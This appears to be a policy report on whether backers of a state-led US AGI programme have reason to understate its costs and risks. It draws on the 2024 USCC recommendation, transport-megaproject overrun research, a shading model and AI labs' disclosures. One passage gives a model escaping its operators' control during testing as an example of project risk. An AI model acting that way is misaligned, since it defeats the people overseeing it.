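# Do advocates of a state-led AGI project have reason to understate its costs and risks?

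## What a state-led AGI project would be, and who has proposed one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. A state-led AGI project is a programme to build it that a government directs, owns or mainly funds, whether or not private companies do the work. The United States has no publicly known programme of this kind as of December 2026. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress called for a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs.

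A programme of that size needs money from Congress. The people best placed to tell Congress what it would cost and what could go wrong include AI companies, security officials and chip makers who might gain if Congress funds it. This raises the question of whether its advocates have reason to understate the costs and risks. To answer it, we need to be clear about what they are proposing, because "a Manhattan Project for AI" could mean anything from a bigger federal contract budget to nationalising the industry.

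The 2024 proposal for a state-led AGI project set two different targets, so nobody can put a single price on the programme. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which made the proposal, defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did everything about as well as a competent professional would meet the first target but not the second, which is closer to what researchers have usually called superintelligence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a commission paper on China's AI strategy, repeated both halves of the definition sixteen months later.

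Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. It is very expensive. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested at least $350 billion in AI capital in 2025. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable models available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The leading American labs are private, and they mostly keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) as trade secrets. So a government that wanted to build AGI would have to decide early what to do about the companies that already have the staff, the compute and the weights.

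### From contracts to ownership

The lightest option is for an agency to contract with a lab for a model or a service, while the lab keeps its staff, data centres and weights. A public-private partnership goes further. The government contributes something the company lacks, such as land, power, cheap loans or guaranteed orders, and gets some say in return. A more state-led project would have the government own the data centres and the finished model. The Manhattan Project was close to this, since the government owned the large plants and companies such as DuPont ran them under contract. Buying out a frontier lab's shareholders would go further still.

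Suppose a data centre for the project is budgeted at $100 billion and costs $150 billion. Under a fixed-price contract, the company should absorb the extra $50 billion. Under a contract that reimburses costs, the taxpayer does. In a partnership, it depends on the terms, which may include a government backstop, meaning a public promise to cover private losses or debts if the venture fails. A backstop can seem almost free when officials sign it and turn out to be the largest cost in the deal. If the government owns the site, the public pays for the whole overrun. Who pays for an optimistic budget therefore depends on the arrangement, and an advocate who doesn't specify one hasn't said who bears the risk of an overrun.

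A government's control over a project need not match its share of the funding. It could pay most of the bills and still let a company decide when a model is safe to release, or it could spend little and insist on a veto. A lot of federal AI spending also falls outside the definition of a state-led AGI project, such as when a department buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff. Spending counts only when the goal is to build AGI and the government directs the work, owns it or pays for most of it.

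### What the commission asked for

Congress created the USCC in October 2000 to report on the national security implications of trade and economic ties with China. It can recommend things to Congress. It can't spend money on a programme or give orders to an agency. In USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted to approve, there are 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners singled out as the most important. The AGI project is the first of the ten. (The vote was on the report as a whole, so it doesn't establish how keen each commissioner was on this item.)

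The commissioners urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. They made two specific requests as part of this recommendation.

The first was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress normally approves money one year at a time. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to several years of purchases, often with a charge if it cancels. That commitment is worth a lot to a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will take years to pay off, but it also makes the programme harder to stop.

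The second was a "DX rating" for items in what the commissioners called the artificial intelligence ecosystem. The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, through which the government can require suppliers to fill its orders first. Orders with the lower rating, DO, take priority over ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders take priority over both. If a chip maker had a DX order for the AGI project and a hospital chain's order for the same chips, the hospital chain would have to wait, a burden that would not appear in the project's budget. The commissioners did not define the ecosystem, so the rating could in principle also cover servers, cooling equipment or electrical transformers.

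Both requests concern paying private companies and getting them supplies. The commissioners did not propose that the government own the resulting model. They named no agency to run the project and nobody with the power to halt it. dig.watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* likewise notes the panel's emphasis on public-private partnerships. Despite its name, the proposal sits somewhere in the middle of the range, and it resembles the Manhattan Project mostly in urgency and scale.

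The recommendation comes from a chapter of the full report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), that also deals with quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. A reader who goes there for the details of the AGI project won't find them:

- **Budget:** none. The commissioners ask for "associated funding" and give no figure. dig.watch also remarked on the lack of specific funding plans.
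- **Schedule:** none, beyond a pace "consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".
- **Risk estimate:** none, whether of the project failing or of AGI causing harm.
- **Safety condition:** none. No test, outside review or security standard has to come before the money or the model.

The commissioners mention AGI only in the recommendation. The discussion of AI that follows covers chips, compute, models, data and the Chinese military, and the commissioners judge that the United States is ahead on most of the inputs. In their closing pages on AI, they discuss at length Chinese firms' use of American open models, those firms' access to restricted chips through cloud services, and the need to keep reviewing export controls. These are arguments for guarding a lead, and the commissioners never explain how they get from there to a crash programme.

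The chapter covers safety mainly as a subject of Chinese diplomacy. A boxed passage describes Beijing's attendance at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, its talks with American officials in Geneva in May 2024, and its reluctance to accept limits on military AI. Elsewhere the commissioners report experts' worries that AI in military decision-making could speed up a crisis, or that one side might poison the other's data. Both are serious dangers of military AI, but the chapter doesn't cover what might go wrong inside an American project to build AGI.

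The commissioners give no price for the programme at the top of their list, which is a little odd because the same chapter includes many other dollar figures. They cite an estimate that Chinese state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, and McKinsey's estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. They even cite a figure of $82 billion for the factories the United States would need to meet its own demand for batteries, though they did not ask Congress to build those factories.

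The missing cost estimate is weak evidence of motive, because an annual report is not a budget request and other recommendations also lack cost estimates. On export controls, the commissioners ask for the "resources necessary to hire more in-house experts" without giving a figure. But that recommendation is much more detailed otherwise. It sets a 30-day deadline for telling Congress about certain export licences, proposes a joint task force with its own budget and staff, and lists the departments that should send people. The recommendation for an AGI project has no comparable detail, though the project would be vastly larger.

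The gap on cost is more likely to be filled than the gap on safety. If Congress turned the recommendation into a bill, the Congressional Budget Office, rather than the advocates, would normally estimate its cost before a final vote. No office has a similar routine duty to estimate how dangerous a bill's subject is, so a risk that the advocates leave out at the start can easily stay out.

Two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still making the case in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed them about the proposal. Axios reported that both parties wanted to outcompete China, and that Congress and the new administration had little intention of regulating AI companies much. Advocates therefore had no obvious need to offer safety conditions to win support.

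### What the government has set up since

Three federal initiatives since then sound much like the commission's project. The oldest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It is a science programme, led by the Department of Energy, that aims to speed up research with AI. Stan reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) that by July 2026 agencies had picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications and committed over $5 billion. Some of that work may well improve AI, but the mission differs from an AGI project because its goal is to produce scientific results rather than the AI itself.

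The second is mostly a matter of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called the change a relabel and contrasted it with the phrase's original meaning. Researchers had used the term for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but in a federal document from October 2026 it may refer to a customer-service chatbot. A budget line for "Super Intelligence" is therefore no evidence that anyone is building AGI, and comparisons with earlier documents need to account for the change in terms.

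Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, giving it the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America in the lead, according to his post quoted in ABC News's *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). It is also supposed to talk to companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Clayton expects the group to review existing law and explore what Congress might do, and that Trump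 had not said what powers the group would have. None of this establishes a laboratory or a budget for one.

There is no public evidence that any of the three is a state project to build AGI. A secret programme is possible in principle, but one on the scale the commission had in mind would be hard to hide, because suppliers and grid operators would notice how much computing hardware and electricity it needed.

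### Racing, control, and the ways an estimate goes wrong

Advocates of a state-led AGI project want it for different reasons. The commission wants the United States to build AGI before China does, and itself uses the word "racing." Others want the state to take AGI out of the hands of competing companies, so that somebody has the authority to slow the work down or stop it. The two groups might support the same bill, but they have reason to understate different risks. Those who want to win a race have reason to play down the dangers of building AGI quickly. Advocates of public control have every reason to talk about those dangers, at least while private labs are building AGI, but they may be too trusting about how well a government would manage them. Both groups have reason to understate the project's price. Many people hold a mixture of the two views, so we can't safely infer a person's bias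 from their support for a project.

In this report, an understatement is a stated cost or risk that is lower than the evidence supports, whatever the motive. Researchers who study large projects have names for two of its causes. Optimism bias is a sincere tendency to expect a plan to go better than such plans usually do. For example, a manager whose last three data centres each took thirty months may honestly believe the next will take eighteen. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately misstating costs, benefits or risks to win approval. For example, an official who has a staff estimate of $300 billion may tell a committee $100 billion because the true figure would lose the vote. The two can look identical to outsiders, who see only that the number was too low. Telling them apart takes evidence of what the person believed at the time, such as an internal memo, and that evidence often emerges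 late or never. Ordinary error can also make an estimate too low, or too high.

The commission's recommendation doesn't fit any of these neatly. Nobody has said what it would cost, so there is no estimate that could be too low. The commissioners described one kind of risk and left out another.

They left out project risk, the harm that building AGI under the programme could cause, such as a model escaping its operators' control during testing. The risk they described is that of inaction, the harm that is supposed to follow if the programme doesn't start, which is usually China getting AGI first. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". The commissioners likewise warn that the balance of power could shift towards China's military if China pulls ahead in the technologies they cover.

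The risk of inaction may be real and large, but it depends on what China is trying to do. Luong, one of the commission's own staff, has since described a Chinese strategy that relies on cheap open models and rapid adoption across the economy, and less on a single breakthrough. Luong leaves open whether Beijing chose that strategy or American chip controls forced it. Presenting a rival as more dangerous than the evidence supports is called threat inflation, and it can make a project look safer even if everything said about the project itself is true. The faster a programme moves to beat China, the less time it has to test what it builds, so an advocate who counts only the danger of coming second will tend to recommend a speed that increases the danger from the project itself.

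## How seeking approval rewards low estimates, and which estimates bend most

A low estimate helps an advocate when the people who approve the money know less than the advocate, decide partly on the estimate, and learn the truth too late to turn back, if at all. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who can't see everything the agent knows. Nobody has finished an AGI project, so the best evidence comes from railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, where researchers can compare the estimated and final costs of hundreds of projects.

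Planners often know more about costs than they say. *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (Flyvbjerg 2007) quotes a British transport planner who told interviewers, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The planner added that it was hard to tell politicians the budget was too low, because high costs reduced the chance of national funding. An AI lab bargaining with Congress over compute would have a similar advantage, because it knows what its last models cost to train and Congress mostly doesn't.

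Projects compete for limited money, so approval depends on the stated figure. Another British interviewee described the process as "passing the test". American cities compete similarly for federal transit grants, and a city that submits an honest budget can lose to one that understates its costs.

Governments rarely withdraw approval from a project once they have given it. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish road and rail projects from their first appearance in the national plan. The government is supposed to decide three times before construction starts, but each new plan usually drops only a few projects, and often none. Estimates rose by almost 60% on average between a project entering the plan and being ready to build, though a minority of projects caused most of that increase and half rose by 20% or less. After the final approval, costs rose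 by only about 4%. The government therefore had a fairly accurate estimate at the last decision, but almost never used it to reject a project. The multiyear contracts that the US-China commission wants for AGI would make stopping even harder.

The person who gains from a low estimate may not be the one blamed when it proves wrong. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) recounts a case from the American planning scholar Martin Wachs. He interviewed a planner who had reluctantly and repeatedly cut a project's cost estimate and raised its passenger forecasts for a local official who wanted a federal grant. When costs came in higher than promised and passengers fewer, reporters asked the official why, and the official blamed the staff's forecasts.

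### How often transport estimates come out low

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. They compared each project's estimated cost at the time of the decision to build with its construction cost at completion, adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. Overruns averaged 28% across all projects, and about 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

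Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argued that honest error can't explain the cost overruns. Forecasters making honest errors should guess too high about as often as too low, and they should improve with practice, but the overruns were about as large at the end of the 70 years of data as at the beginning. The researchers also doubted that optimism was the cause. It might explain a low estimate from somebody planning a first railway, but a whole profession seemed unlikely to stay optimistic for decades without noticing. They thought incentives were a better explanation, because a low estimate helps to win approval and the penalties for being wrong are usually small. They concluded that strategic misrepresentation, which they were willing to call lying, fits the data best, but they did not claim "final proof" because they had measured costs and not intentions.

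Road estimates were the least biased, perhaps because of incentives. The federal government gives American states most of their highway money by formula, so a state road department has less need to make any one project look cheap, and would rather know what it can afford. Large rail projects and bridges more often have to win a vote or a competition. The paper presents this explanation as speculation, and roads are also simpler to build than tunnels, which could account for some of the difference.

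### Lying, error or selection

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, called the 2002 conclusion unfounded. They objected that the 258 projects didn't represent transport projects in general, and that measuring from the decision to build inflates the overrun, because planners change and enlarge a project before they sign contracts. They attributed most overruns to changes of scope and complexity, and called "error or lie" a false choice.

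Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had said in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative, but had expected the true record to be worse because managers of bad projects tend to withhold their data. Later datasets of 806 and then 2,062 projects gave similar results, and Love's earlier study of 58 Australian projects had found overruns in 95% of them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues defended measuring overruns from the estimate available at the time of the decision, because they wanted to know whether decision-makers had good information then. On scope and complexity, they answered that planners know projects grow and still fail to allow for it. The two sides argued again in 2019, and neither changed its position.

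The reply is convincing on the size and direction of the errors. The critics produced no comparable dataset in which estimates were right on average. They have a better case on the "false choice". The 2002 paper rejected optimism as a primary cause, but the 2018 reply calls delusion and deception "complementary", which is some way towards the critics' position.

A stronger objection to inferring lies from overruns is that selection can produce overruns by itself. Suppose three contractors offer to build the same data centre, which would cost any of them $100 billion. Their honest estimates are $80 billion, $100 billion and $120 billion, which are right on average. The government picks the cheapest and ends up with a 25% overrun, though nobody lied. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that this happens whenever uncertain estimates influence which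 projects go ahead. To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 candidate projects from Sweden, added random errors to their costs and benefits, and selected the 100 that looked like the best value. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects overran by about 15% on average. At 50%, they overran by about 30%, which is roughly what Flyvbjerg found in real projects. They say this refutes Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, since planners may be lying as well.

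The evidence for lying therefore rests mainly on the interviews, in which planners in two countries admitted to cutting figures or keeping quiet about them. These admissions are good evidence that lying happens, but they don't reliably show how often. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Eliasson says there is still no consensus on the main causes of overruns. Still, the record supports a strong expectation that the estimate used to sell a large project will be too low, whether or not its author believes it.

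### A model of shading

The discussion so far concerns only financial costs. Advocates of an AGI project would also have to address its dangers, and there is no set of finished projects, like the 258 used for costs, for comparing predicted and actual risk. A simple model can at least show what would cause one kind of estimate to be understated more than the other. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions.

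Suppose an advocate has an honest estimate in mind and states a figure that is lower by an amount s. Call this shading. The advocate chooses s to make the following as large as possible:

aVs − qks²/(2w)

- **a** is how much each unit of shading raises the chance of approval.
- **V** is what approval is worth to the advocate.
- **q** is the exposure probability, the chance that an understatement comes to light while someone can still hold its author to account.
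- **k** sets how heavy the penalty is if that happens.
- **w** is the width of the defensible range, meaning the spread of estimates that an advocate could give without being plainly wrong.

The first term, aVs, is the expected gain from shading, and the second is the expected penalty. The penalty grows with the square of s because people blame an advocate disproportionately more for a large miss than for a small one. It shrinks as w grows because a low figure is easier to defend when respectable estimates already differ widely.

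The Channel Tunnel shows how promoters can defend a low estimate that falls within a plausible range. Its owner, Eurotunnel, told investors in 1987 that 10% would be a "reasonable allowance" for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the prospectus gave the best possible outcome, which many investors would have taken for the likely one. Such an estimate can be defended as a best case, which makes it hard to prove that anyone lied.

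To find the best amount of shading, consider one small step further. It brings an extra gain of aV and adds qks/w to the expected penalty. The advocate should keep going until the two are equal, which gives:

s* = aVw/(qk)

An advocate lowers an estimate further when approval is worth more to them, when a lower estimate does more to win approval, or when the range of defensible estimates is wider. They lower it less when they are more likely to be exposed or when the penalties are heavier.

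Suppose V and k are both 1 and, for now, that shading helps equally with cost and with risk, so that a is 1 for both. For cost, let w = 1 and q = 0.9, because estimates of what a data centre will cost differ only within limits, and the actual cost eventually becomes known. For risk, let w = 2 and q = 0.3, because experts disagree much more about the danger of AGI, and events are a poor check on their estimates. If a project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and its advocate puts the chance at 1%, then nine times in ten nothing goes wrong and the advocate appears to have been right. Even a disaster wouldn't prove the 1% figure false, since unlikely things do happen.

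| Case | a | w | q | k | Best shading, s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Risk | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Risk, with a sixfold penalty | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Risk, when approvers never ask | 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk, when fear helps win approval | −1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | −6.7 |

The units are arbitrary, so 6.7 is not a percentage and only the ratio between the figures is meaningful. On these assumptions, the advocate understates risk six times as much as cost. The wider range for risk accounts for a factor of two, and the lower chance that the understatement is exposed accounts for a factor of three.

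A penalty six times as heavy for understating risk would make the two equal. Better monitoring alone would not, because even if exposure were certain (q = 1), the advocate would still shade risk by 2 because its range is wider. If the chance of exposure were 3% instead of 30%, the penalty would have to be sixty times as heavy. Penalties that large are hard to imagine for something an official or executive said years earlier while in good standing.

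Checking an estimate before approval looks more promising, because the approver can still say no. Eliasson cites studies finding that outside review of early estimates sharply reduced overruns in Norway, and that Britain reduced its overruns by basing estimates on the results of similar past projects. This doesn't show that planners had been lying, since a reviewer would correct honest optimism too. An AGI project could use the British method for its data centres, since companies have already built many, but not to estimate the chance of losing control of an AGI, because there are no past cases.

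### When approvers never ask, and when fear helps

The sixfold gap depends on approvers caring equally about cost and risk, and they may not. If understating the cost did more than six times as much to win approval as understating the risk, the cost would be understated more. Congress may well pay more attention to cost, since that is the only one of the two for which it routinely gets an official estimate.

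In the limiting case where approvers never ask about risk, a = 0 and the best amount of shading is zero. But the advocate then has no reason to give an estimate at all. An estimate takes work and gives opponents something to quote, so it is easiest to leave risk out. One of the British interviewees in Flyvbjerg's lecture described something close to this. Until then there had "not been much focus on the quality of risk analysis", so promoters concentrated on showing the benefits.

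Promoters also leave safety out more deliberately, because it costs money. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, they may ignore safety and environmental concerns at the start to help a project survive, even though they will have to deal with those concerns later. Planners use the term "salami tactics" for introducing such costs a slice at a time. Leaving out safety therefore understates both the project's risk and its cost. A low budget can also crowd out safety work, as *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg 2005) suggests happened with the Space Shuttle.

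If fear helps win approval, a and the best amount of shading are both negative, so the advocate overstates the risk. Advocates of public control are in this position when they describe private labs. The wide range and the low chance of exposure make overstating just as easy as understating, since nobody can easily disprove a frightening number either. Warnings from AI labs might be an example, although a sincerely alarmed lab would say much the same things.

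One advocate can do several of these at once. In a speech to Congress, an advocate might give a price at the bottom of the defensible range, dwell on the danger of China getting AGI first, and never mention that the American project could go wrong. The price is a misstatement if the evidence supports a higher one, which anyone with the evidence can check. The danger from China may be an overstatement, which can also be checked, at least in principle. Leaving out the project's own risk is an omission, and because it involves no false statement, critics have to show that the advocate knew of the danger or had a duty to look for it. The US-China commission's recommendation omits both a price and a risk estimate, though this doesn't show that anyone left them out on purpose.

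### What the model leaves out

The advocate in the model knows the honest figure and decides how far to depart from it. Many real advocates will believe their own low figures. A person whose career or company depends on a project may find the hopeful evidence more convincing, and then sincerely repeat a low estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this self-deception and don't count it as lying. They doubt that it explains much, because experienced forecasters should have learned better, but they accept it as a credible explanation when people are estimating a kind of project for the first or second time. Everyone who estimates the cost or danger of building AGI is in that position. But Flyvbjerg also argues that misrepresentation explains more, and optimism less, when a project is large and under heavy political pressure, as an AGI project would be. The transport research therefore doesn't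 show whether to expect self-deception or misrepresentation from AGI's advocates.

In the model, approvers also tend to believe the estimates they are given. In practice, members of Congress who have watched a few weapons programmes overrun may add 50% to any cost estimate they hear. That protects them on average, but it can also make understatement more common, because honest advocates have their figures inflated along with everyone else's. Risk estimates would be much harder to correct this way, since Congress has no record of past errors from which to work out how much to add.

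The model also lets advocates shade their estimates beyond the defensible range if they accept the chance of a penalty, and the first two results in the table both exceed that range. Some people would refuse to go that far. If every advocate stopped at the edge of the range, the best shading would be 1 for cost and 2 for risk, and the gap would fall from sixfold to twofold. Advocates would still shade risk more, but a modest difference in how much approvers care about each estimate could cancel that gap.

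Finally, a catastrophe caused by AGI could kill the official who approved the project and the executive who built it, whereas a contractor who gives a low estimate for a tunnel doesn't expect to be inside when it floods. This danger lowers V, the value of approval, which reduces the shading of cost and risk estimates in the same proportion. It gives advocates an extra reason to be candid about risk only if a low risk estimate would weaken precautions and so make the catastrophe more likely. Advocates who think the danger is tiny, or that it would be worse for China to build AGI first, will feel very little of this restraint.

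## What AI labs stand to gain or lose, and how they describe the risks

None of the leading American labs appears to have publicly asked the state to direct, own or mainly fund the building of AGI, so they are more likely to be contractors for a state-led project than advocates of it. OpenAI has, however, asked for a great deal of government support, and Anthropic's chief executive has asked for laws that would let the government block risky training.

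What AI labs would gain from a state-led AGI project depends on its form. If the government signed large contracts with the labs and left their ownership alone, they could make a lot of money. If it bought them out or took charge of their research, shareholders and executives could lose much of what they have built. Either way, a lab has some reason to play down the danger of its own models, because alarming test results could delay payments under a contract and would be the best argument for a takeover.

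### What OpenAI has asked for

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent the White House science office a letter whose proposals cover most of what a state project could give a lab (Lehane, 2025).

| Kind of help | What OpenAI proposed | Who would benefit most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year | Power companies and large users, including AI data centres |
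| Permits | Faster environmental reviews and grid connections | Builders of data centres and power lines |
| Tax credits | Extending a credit for chip factories to AI servers, AI data centres and grid parts | Data-centre owners and manufacturers |
| Loans and guarantees | Grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity | Makers of transformers, cables, metals and chip materials |
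| Legal protection | Federal override of state laws on frontier-model safety, for companies that work with a federal testing centre | AI labs |
| A government customer | "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centres for government AI, plus quicker security approvals | AI labs and data-centre builders |

By Lehane's figures, the United States added 51 gigawatts of power in 2024 and China added 429. The power target is about twice the US figure. Lehane used the gap between the two countries to present faster permits and cheaper capital as ways to keep ahead of China.

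The legal protection would free companies from some state safety laws if they cooperated with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Lehane also wanted to exempt sensitive technical data that companies share with the centre from freedom-of-information requests. That might well encourage them to share more, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check what a lab had told the government about its models.

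Lehane did not ask for help protecting model weights from theft, which is one of the more valuable things a state project could offer, although classified data centres would provide some of that protection. OpenAI might need the help. Independent researchers found bugs that exposed employees' internal communications, and others that would have let the researchers see the company's code, according to a *New York Times* report carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

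Lehane's letter cites an internal OpenAI analysis, which found that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP growth over three years. The letter doesn't estimate what the tax credits, grants and loans would cost taxpayers. OpenAI had announced plans for over $400 billion of investment in its Stargate data centres over three years, and a 25% tax credit on $400 billion of that would cost the Treasury $100 billion. As with the commission's report, the omission is weak evidence of motive, but it leaves readers with a figure only for the benefits.

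Lehane also presented one drawback as a benefit. To carry out its building plans, OpenAI would need an estimated 20% of the country's existing workforce in some skilled trades, such as specialised electricians and mechanics. Lehane described this as an opportunity for Americans to train for good jobs, and it may be one. But until enough people have trained, anyone building a hospital or a factory will compete with OpenAI for the same electricians.

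### The backstop dispute

Nine days after the letter, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a business conference that the government could help attract investment in AI by guaranteeing loans. Critics took this as a request for a government backstop. Friar retracted the remark that night, in a post quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*: "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point."

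Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further the next day, writing that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). A day later, officials said the administration had no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

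Several people then noticed the October letter and thought it contradicted Altman, including Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025). The two are mostly consistent, because Lehane asked for loan guarantees for manufacturers and Altman denied wanting them for OpenAI's data centres. Altman drew the same distinction, calling guarantees for chip plants "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", as PYMNTS reported. But OpenAI had also published a paper in September 2025 that called for federal loan guarantees to help AI firms buy American-made chips, and OpenAI buys a lot of chips. The tax credit would go to data centres too. So Altman's denial was accurate about loan guarantees for data centres, but it did not mean that OpenAI wanted no public money.

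Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, read the requests much less charitably. She wrote to OpenAI that it seemed to be "laying the groundwork" for government guarantees, and asked when it would seek or accept public support. According to a further letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, OpenAI asked for guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its commercial data centres. That goes beyond Lehane's letter, which ties the Act to manufacturing and raw materials. But Warren's broader worry is reasonable. Cheap loans to transformer makers get OpenAI its transformers sooner, and their cost will appear in the public accounts as support for manufacturing, where few people would look for spending on AI.

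Altman came closest to endorsing a state project in the same long post. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, Altman wrote that it might make sense for governments to build and own their own AI infrastructure, "but then the upside of that should flow to the ...". A government that owns data centres isn't necessarily building AGI in them. Still, Altman conceded that the government should get the upside, whereas AI companies are usually accused of wanting the public to take the losses while they keep the gains.

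### What a lab could lose

By mid-2026 politicians were discussing partial government ownership of the labs. President Trump talked in June about the government acquiring stakes in AI companies on the public's behalf. OpenAI then proposed giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026). Also in June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake, which in OpenAI's case would have been worth $426 billion at the same valuation.

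These proposals would change who owns the labs. They wouldn't by themselves create a state-led AGI project, but they show what a lab might be bargaining over. Reporters described OpenAI's offer as an attempt to ease political pressure, and giving up 5% is better for its shareholders than giving up half. A lab in that position will want officials to think it is doing well and behaving responsibly. Admitting that a model had nearly got out of control would make it harder to argue that the government should stay a minority shareholder.

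Anthropic has already experienced some loss of control. It asked the Pentagon to assure it that nobody would use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

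The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) describes both rulings. If the appeals ruling stands, a lab that joins a state project can expect trouble for trying to keep a say over how the government uses its models. Other labs may also conclude that it is unwise to tell the Pentagon that a particular use is too dangerous.

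A lab inside a state project would probably also lose some freedom to publish. Much of the work would be classified, so researchers who now build their reputations on papers might have to go years without publishing. Some would leave, which would hurt both the project and the lab.

### What labs say when the penalty changes

The consequences of leaving out a danger depend on whom a lab is addressing. Knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime, but a company sending policy proposals to the White House can generally leave out any subject it likes. Leaving a serious risk out of a share prospectus, which describes a company to investors, can be enough for investors to sue. If labs write far more about danger in a prospectus than in a lobbying letter, the letter is probably not a full account of what they believe.

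In his letter, Lehane mentioned "the risks posed by frontier AI systems" in passing and asked for easier licensing of safety tests that touch on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but he did not discuss catastrophe or loss of control over a model. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported the warning from a Reuters account and noted that the same document sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

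This comparison is weaker than it looks because it is between two different companies, and Anthropic had been talking about catastrophic risk for years. A prospectus warning also gives a company a defence if investors lose money and sue, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is possible, but very weak evidence of how likely the company thinks one is.

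Anthropic's statements about its own research make a better test, because within three months it described to several audiences how much its AI models were speeding up the work of building the next ones. That speedup matters for safety because a lab whose models improve much faster than before has less time to test each one before the next arrives.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Brinsa (2026) compared the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading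 indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so they disputed only one input to the risk estimate.

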